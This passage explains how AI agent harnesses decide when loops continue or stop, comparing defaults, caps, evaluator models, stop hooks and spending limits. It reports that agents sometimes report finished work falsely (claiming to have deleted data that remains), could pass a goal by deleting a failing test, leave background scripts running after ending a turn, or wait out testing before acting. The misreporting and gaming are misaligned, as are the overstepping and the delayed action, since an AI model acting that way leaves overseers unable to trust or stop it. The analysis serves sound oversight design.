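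This is a good reason not to treat a positive test result as an alarm. The argument does apply to the weather assistant, but there the chain is short, the user is waiting for the answer, and each new prompt contains little beyond the forecast the user asked for. A wake-up tool can change all of this. The calls may come while the user is asleep, and the prompt may be an instruction the model wrote for itself days earlier. When the model determines whether the agent is called, when, and with what prompt, people have fewer chances to step in. The three questions are more informative here than a single label such as "multi-step agent".

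Asking for one more call is very different from running indefinitely if the model can ask only once. But if the harness lets the model ask again in every call, the series can continue with no fixed end, even though the model never requests more than one call at a time. Each request in a long series could be as reasonable as the only request in a short one. If each call leads to another with probability *q*, independently of the rest, the average number of calls is 1/(1 − *q*). That is 2 calls when *q* is 50 percent, 10 when it is 90 percent and 100 when it is 99 percent.

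The length of the series also matters for policy. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that regulation should depend on the extent of an agent's autonomous operations. One of its concerns is an agent that behaves harmlessly until a predetermined date, by which time people have tested and deployed it. A purely query-driven system could act on such a plan only if somebody queried it after that date, while an agent that can schedule its own calls would not have to wait for a query.

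A harness can allow one more call without allowing a series, but it has to enforce that limit. Hermes does this by not giving scheduled runs the scheduling tool. A more flexible harness could allow, say, 20 calls for each user message and subtract one for every call, including those a timer or watcher makes later. It would have to keep the count where the model can't change it and carry it over to new sessions. A model called with a fresh prompt can't tell whether it is on the second call or the two-hundredth unless the harness includes the number.

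## Who holds the stop condition

A cap in the harness, such as 20 calls for each user message, ends a sequence whatever the model writes. Most sequences end before they reach a cap, usually because the model treats the work as finished. To find out who controls the end of a run, it helps to ask four things:

1. Who proposes to stop?
2. Who judges the proposal?
3. Who can stop the loop regardless?
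4. What happens if nobody says anything?

In the last question, "nobody says anything" means that the model outputs neither a continuation request nor a stop command, and no person steps in.

### What six designs do with silence

| Design | Who proposes to stop | Who judges the proposal | Who or what can stop it regardless | If nobody says anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT | The model, by leaving out the heartbeat flag | Nobody, though a failed tool call overrides it | The person running the program | Stop until the next event |
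| AutoGPT | The model, with `task_complete` | The user, or nobody in continuous mode | The user, or the continuous limit if set | Continue (with approval on, wait for the user) |
| Claude Code's self-paced `/loop` | The model, with `stop` | Nobody | The user, or the seven-day expiry | One fallback call, then stop |
| OpenClaw's heartbeat | Normally nobody, since a silent reply ends only the turn | Nobody | The owner, by turning heartbeats off | Run at the next tick |
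| Claude Code's `/goal` | The model, by ending its turn | A second model | The user, or the harness after certain errors or several turns without tool use | Continue until the harness gives up |
| Copilot CLI's autopilot | The model, with a tool that marks the task as complete | Nobody | The user, a limit on restarts, or a spending limit if set | Continue up to the limit, then stop |

The last column matters most when an agent runs unattended. Suppose a user leaves at 21:00 and a fault makes the model produce only neutral output until 9:00. MemGPT makes no further calls unless a timer is running. The self-paced loop runs one more turn at about 21:20 and ends. Autopilot restarts the model a few times, probably within minutes, and `/goal` stops after several turns. OpenClaw runs 24 heartbeats. AutoGPT in continuous mode makes 4,320 calls if each takes ten seconds.

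The model behaves identically in all six cases, so the difference comes entirely from the default. Because of such cases, Anthropic made Claude Code's recurring tasks expire after seven days, a limit it says "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run." OpenClaw's heartbeat has no such limit and runs until the owner turns it off.

To stop a loop, a person also has to know the right control. In AutoGPT, Ctrl+C ended the program. In a background Claude Code session, pressing Ctrl+C twice while the model is idle only disconnects the user's terminal, and the next wake-up of a self-paced loop stays scheduled. The user has to press Esc first to end the loop.

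### `/goal`: a second model judges the work

In the ordinary loop, the model's proposal to stop takes effect at once. In the goal-based loops described earlier, a second model can refuse it. The user starts such a loop in Claude Code by typing `/goal` and a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass". Each time Claude ends a turn, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to an *evaluator*, a small, fast model that returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

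```
when Claude ends its turn:
    verdict, reason = evaluator(condition, conversation)
    if verdict is "met":
        clear the goal and record success
    else if verdict is "impossible":
        clear the goal and record failure
    else if Claude has used no tools for several turns:
        warn the user and wait, with the goal still set
    else:
        start another turn with reason as guidance
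```

Anthropic explains the reason for this arrangement in its guide to loops. It writes that with a stated condition, Claude doesn't have to decide what is good enough, which might lead it to end the loop early. An invented run with three failing tests might go as follows.

| Turn | What Claude does | Verdict | What the harness does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixes two tests and runs all of them, with one failure | Not yet met, because one test fails | Starts turn 2 with that reason |
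| 2 | Edits the code again and writes that the tests should now pass | Not yet met, because no run shows it | Starts turn 3 with that reason |
| 3 | Runs the tests, with no failures | Met | Clears the goal |

The second verdict depends on a careful evaluator, since a lax one might accept the statement in turn 2. The evaluator cannot run commands or open files, so it can judge only from what Claude has brought into the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to name a measurable result and the check that would prove it, for instance that `npm test` exits without an error. It also recommends listing anything that must not change, such as other test files. Without such a constraint, Claude could meet the condition in the example by deleting the failing test.

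Because the evaluator relies on the conversation, Claude has some indirect influence over the verdict. If Claude explains at length why a test can't pass on this machine, the evaluator reads that explanation and is more likely to answer "impossible". This is useful if the explanation is correct, because Claude would otherwise keep working on a goal that can't be reached. But if Claude has misdiagnosed a difficult but solvable problem, the evaluator can't check this independently.

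The user can add "or stop after 20 turns" to a goal's condition, but this limit is only part of the text that the evaluator judges. Claude reports its progress against the limit, and the evaluator decides from the conversation whether 20 turns have passed, so a miscount could prolong the run. The harness keeps its own count for the status display, but resets it to zero when the user resumes a saved session.

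`/goal` removes the need for a new prompt after each turn, but it doesn't change which tool calls need approval. In manual mode, a goal can stall all night until someone approves a test command. For unattended work, the user also has to turn on auto mode, which approves tool calls within a turn.

Errors can end a goal too. If the credit balance runs out or the model is unavailable, the harness clears the goal and the user has to set it again. After a temporary fault, such as an overloaded server, the harness retries up to three times and then pauses the goal.

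If a background command is still running when Claude ends its turn, the harness postpones the evaluation. After 30 minutes it sends Claude a *check-in*, a list of the running tasks with instructions to keep waiting for those that are progressing and to fix or stop those that are stuck. The next check-in comes an hour later and further ones every two hours, but if the session is idle, the harness starts no more than three before the user writes again. If a command hangs at midnight while the user is away, the check-ins come at about 0:30, 1:30 and 3:30. If Claude doesn't resolve the problem at any of them, the goal will still be set in the morning, but nothing will be working on it. Earlier versions had no cap on idle check-ins.

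### Autopilot: stopping in the right form

Copilot's autopilot mode also overrides some of the model's attempts to stop, but without evaluating the work. The harness restarts the loop unless the model has called the `task_complete` tool. GitHub (2026) recommends the mode for tasks that a user trusts the agent to handle from start to finish.

The harness thus checks the form of the model's proposal to stop. Suppose the task is to repair three files. A model that repairs all three and writes "All three files are fixed" has to continue because it used plain text, while a model that repairs one and calls `task_complete` can stop. The rule doesn't prevent a model from stopping too early by mistake, and it could lead a model that has finished to make unnecessary changes.

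GitHub introduced a limit in May 2026 to keep the restarts from going on forever. According to the release notes *npm @github/copilot 1.0.40* (2026), autopilot sends at most five continuation messages by default, and the user can change the number with `--max-autopilot-continues`. The limit doesn't cap work between messages, so a model that makes 300 tool calls and then calls `task_complete` without needing a continuation message uses none of the five.

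Ten days later GitHub fixed a related fault. Users can set their own code to run when the agent stops, and *npm @github/copilot 1.0.45* (2026) lists a fix that makes this code run properly when the agent stops through `task_complete`. Before the fix, a check set up this way could have missed the stops that autopilot treats as final.

Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, has a separate mode with the same name. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* says the mode approves all tools automatically and works until the agent determines that the task is complete. Techzine reports that version 1.124 enabled the mode by default for all users, though they still have to select it. In the same report, Microsoft calls deciding when a task is complete one of the hardest problems for an autonomous agent, because stopping early leaves work undone and stopping late wastes tokens and time.

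### Stop hooks and shell loops

`/goal` is a ready-made version of a more general mechanism. A *Stop hook* is a check that the user writes and Claude Code runs whenever Claude finishes responding. If the check refuses the stop, the harness calls Claude again with the reason. The hook applies to every session within its scope, whereas a goal lasts for one session at most. It can take several forms, including these three:

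| Type of hook | What it can examine | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Anything a script can test, such as whether the tests pass | Ordinary code |
| Prompt | The information the harness passes to it | A model, in one call |
| Agent | Files and the results of commands | A model that can use tools, for up to 50 rounds |

A prompt hook can also return a verdict that the condition is impossible, which lets Claude stop. An agent hook can't return that verdict, but it is harder to mislead because it can inspect the code itself. Anthropic still labels agent hooks experimental and recommends command hooks for regular use.

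A badly written Stop hook could block every attempt to stop, so Anthropic has the harness override a hook after it blocks eight times in a row with no tool call in between. Suppose a hook requires all tests to pass, but one test needs a server that no longer exists. If Claude responds to each block by explaining the problem, it can stop after the eighth. If Claude reruns the tests after each block, each run is a tool call and resets the count. The harness treats tool use as a sign of progress, so it can't distinguish a model that is making progress from one that keeps trying something hopeless.

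Anthropic recommends that the script check a field showing whether it has already sent Claude back to work and, if so, allow the stop. The hook can then block a stop only once. A user can also interrupt at any time, because Stop hooks do not run after an interruption.

A plain shell loop restarts the whole agent program from outside. The shell is the part of an operating system that runs typed commands, and it can repeat a command with a few words of code:

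```
while true; do
    claude -p "Continue the work described in PLAN.md"
done
```

In this loop, `-p` makes Claude Code run one prompt without a user present and then exit, and the shell starts it again. Unless the script resumes the old session, the new one has no record of the previous conversation, so any progress has to be saved in files. The shell starts another run whatever the model's final reply is, even "finished", because nothing reads the reply.

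Replacing the first line with `until npm test; do` gives the loop a stop condition. The shell then runs the tests before each round and ends the loop once they pass. Ordinary code therefore controls when the loop stops, based on tests of the software rather than on what the model writes about it. But if the tests can never pass, this loop also runs until a person ends it.

### What a limit counts

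Most harnesses back up these judgements with a number. The defaults vary widely, partly because they count different things:

| Limit | Default | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI, autopilot | 5 | Messages that restart the loop |
| Claude Code, Stop hook | 8 | Refusals in a row with no tool call in between |
| Claude Code, agent hook | 50 | Rounds of tool use by the agent that checks the work |
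| Claude Code, `/goal` | 3 | Idle check-ins since the user's last message |
| Hermes, `/loop` | 100 | Wake-ups |
| Anthropic's agent development kit | None | Rounds of tool use |

A count can detect that a run is long without any judgement about the task, and it catches a runaway loop even if nobody foresaw the cause. It cannot detect whether the run is making progress. After 50 calls, the count is the same for an agent that has converted 50 of 100 files and one that has read the same file 50 times.

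Any limit on calls will stop some runs that would have finished or let some stuck runs continue. Suppose an operator caps each run at 50 calls. Out of 100 runs, 10 would need between 51 and 200 calls to finish, and 5 are stuck and would never finish. Raising the cap to 200 lets the 10 long runs finish, but it also gives the 5 stuck runs another 150 calls each, or 750 in total. Whether the higher cap is worthwhile depends on the price of a call and on what the stuck agents do. An agent that keeps rereading a file only wastes money, but one that keeps resending an e-mail could send 150 more unwanted messages.

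A count of calls is also a poor guide to spending, since a call with a long prompt can cost many times as much as one with a short prompt. GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) describes a limit on the credits an agent spends in one session, including those spent by helper agents and on condensing the history. GitHub recommends it especially for automated work that nobody monitors. Spending can slightly exceed the limit because the cost of a response is known only after it arrives. An unattended run ends when it reaches the limit. In an interactive session, the program pauses and asks the user to raise or adjust the limit, then continues from the same point.

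### Which error is more common?

Cemri and colleagues looked for both errors in systems where several language-model agents work together. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven such systems and sorted their failures into a classification called MAST, which they developed with six expert annotators. In 1,642 recorded runs, three types of failure bear on stopping:

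| Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| Not recognizing that the conditions for ending are met | 12.4% |
| Ending too early | 6.2% |

Failing to stop was twice as common as stopping too early, and repetition was more common than either. These are shares of the failures, not of all runs. Repetition is also not always a stopping problem, since an agent can repeat a step and still finish on time. Other versions of the paper give different shares, and the models are now old.

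The balance probably depends on the task and the harness as much as on the model. In the tests of AutoGPT-style agents described earlier, the weaker models mostly stopped too soon. GPT-5.4 also stopped too soon when it had to keep watching a web page where nothing happened. In a group of agents, someone has to recognize that everyone's work is complete before the group can stop, and each agent may leave that to the others.

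Cemri and colleagues also found that adding a checker did not guarantee a correct result. Several of the systems had an agent to verify the result, but its checks were often superficial, such as whether a program compiled. An evaluator that approves any program that compiles would end the run on time even if the program didn't work.

*DIG to Heal* (2026) defines the two errors so that software can detect them without understanding the task. It records the agents' work as a graph of events, such as messages and requests, and links each event to the later agent call that handles it. A run should submit its result once, after the agents have handled every event that is still reachable. If it submits while any of these events are unhandled, it has ended too early. If all of them have been handled and no result arrives within a reasonable time, it has failed to end. If work remains but every agent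 is waiting, the run is deadlocked.

For example, an agent might submit a program while a request to test it is still waiting for the tester. The graph would show the open request, and a harness could refuse the submission. But if no agent had asked for a test, the graph would show nothing outstanding and the untested program would pass. The method can't detect work that the task needed but no agent started.

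A related failure occurs when the agents belong to different people or companies and cannot see each other's information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) calls it "filing with a request outstanding" and matches it to early ending in MAST. For example, an agent might file a form while it still needs a figure from another company's agent. No common harness keeps a graph of the open requests, so the filing agent has to track its own requests.

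### Endless work in "Agents of Chaos"

Shapira and colleagues tried to get OpenClaw agents to keep running. The idea came from a false alarm. Two of their agents had been replying to each other at length, and an owner who feared an infinite loop took one of them down. It turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages. The owner could stop the exchange regardless of what the agents wrote, but was wrong about what was keeping it going.

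In the tests that followed, someone other than the owner made four requests to agents called Ash and Flux, both of which used the model Kimi K2.5:

| Request | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Keep checking for changed files until nothing changes | Ash found one changed file and checked again at growing intervals | Ash stopped after about three minutes |
| Write the time of each check into a file, and watch that file | Ash started two background scripts without an end | Ash announced that the setup was complete, and the scripts kept running |
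| Compare notes with the other agent | Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself | Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes |
| Answer each of the other agent's messages with thoughts and a question | The agents wrote to each other for at least nine days | The exchange went on for over a week before the owner intervened |

The first request contained a reachable stop condition, and Ash applied it sensibly. In the second, each check changed the file that Ash was supposed to watch. Ash handed the job to ordinary scripts and ended its turn, so its inference calls stopped promptly. A limit on model calls would not have stopped the scripts, because they never called the model. When the user asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to shut down, but it left the existing processes running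 and offered to build a larger version.

The fourth request had no stop condition. Each message needed a reply, and each reply ended with a question. The agents went on to design a protocol for working together, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens in nine days, less than OpenClaw's estimate for a single heartbeat in a long conversation. The case is still worrying because a person without authority over the agents started an open-ended exchange with one instruction.

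Shapira and colleagues designed these requests to provoke endless work, so the results don't show how often it arises by accident. They do show that an agent can end its turn with a final report and leave behind a script or schedule that continues the work. The person who reads the report may never learn of it.

The study is also relevant to evaluators that read only the conversation. In several cases an agent reported that it had completed a task, but the state of the computer contradicted the report. For example, an agent reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. A second model that read only the report would have had little reason to object.

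### How often people interrupt, and how often Claude pauses

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users stop a coding agent. In Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026 where a user could follow the work, people with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. As users gained experience, they also let Claude run with full automatic approval of its actions more often, from about 20 percent of sessions at first to over 40 percent by their 750th session.

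According to Anthropic, new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action first, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more correction. In either case, the person's role changes from judging each step to holding a stop that works whatever the agent is doing.

Claude ended turns to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap grew with the difficulty of the task. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons:

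| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
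| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the second reason for interrupting seems to be a complaint that a run went on too long. Most of the others involve information that only one side had. For example, an evaluator model could not have supplied the missing password, and Claude had no way to know that the user already had enough help.

The figures do not show whether Claude pauses at the right moments. Anthropic notes that some of Claude's questions may be unnecessary and that product features such as a planning mode may prompt others. The typical turn also lasted only about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, and agents have since become able to do much longer jobs.

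The sessions provide little evidence about clock heartbeats and overnight loops, where a question may wait for hours. A separate sample of tool calls from other companies' agents includes automated health checks during heartbeats. Claude rated these 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, which suggests that people mostly gave heartbeats harmless work. In the same sample, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Long, complicated runs had the least supervision per action, and they are also the hardest to supervise step by step.

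### The model's judgement and an outside stop

The case for letting the model decide when to stop is that it usually has the most information. It has read the files and the results of its tool calls, and it can recognize that a job is finished after three steps or needs 300. A counter tracks only the number of steps, and a person who returns after two hours may not know even that. Stopping the model from outside can also interrupt it at a bad moment, such as halfway through moving data between databases.

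The case against letting the model decide when to stop is that a model that misunderstands the task will often also misjudge whether the task is done. A model that misreads "fix the login page" as "fix the page's layout" will do the wrong work and then mistakenly report success. An outside limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so it works equally well when the model is confused, is misled by a document it has read, or produces nothing usable. The limit only works if the model doesn't interfere with it.

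The designs combine these sources of control in different ways. Write M for "the model proposes to stop", E for "the evaluator accepts", U for "the user stops it" and L for "a limit applies". Then, roughly:

*ordinary loop: stop if M or U or L*

*`/goal`: stop if (M and E) or U or L*

Adding a condition that must also be met before a run can stop makes an early stop less likely and a long run more likely, while adding one that can stop the run by itself has the opposite effect. An evaluator that must approve the stop therefore helps prevent early stops, but it makes an outside limit more necessary.

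How much an evaluator helps depends on whether its mistakes are independent of the model's. Suppose the model wrongly declares 10 percent of jobs finished, and the evaluator accepts 20 percent of unfinished work on average. If their mistakes are independent, wrong results get through in 2 percent of jobs. If the evaluator reads only the model's own account and accepts it every time, the figure stays at 10 percent. Checks that inspect the files or run the tests are valuable because they don't rely on that account.

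An evaluator also sometimes rejects finished work. If it does so with probability *c* at each check, it adds an average of *c*/(1 − *c*) turns to a finished job. At 20 percent, that is a quarter of a turn. An extra turn does little harm if the model merely repeats its answer, but more if the model changes code that was already correct.

Whether it matters more to prevent early stops or late ones depends on whether a user is watching. If one is, letting the model decide when it is finished, as the ordinary loop does, does little harm, because the user can correct an early stop with one more message. For an unattended job with a clear test of success, an evaluator or a script is worth the extra turns, provided that ordinary code also enforces a limit. A recurring check has no natural end for a model or an evaluator to recognize, because finding nothing new today doesn't mean there will be nothing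 new tomorrow. The most useful stop condition for such a check is an expiry date, after which someone has to request it again.
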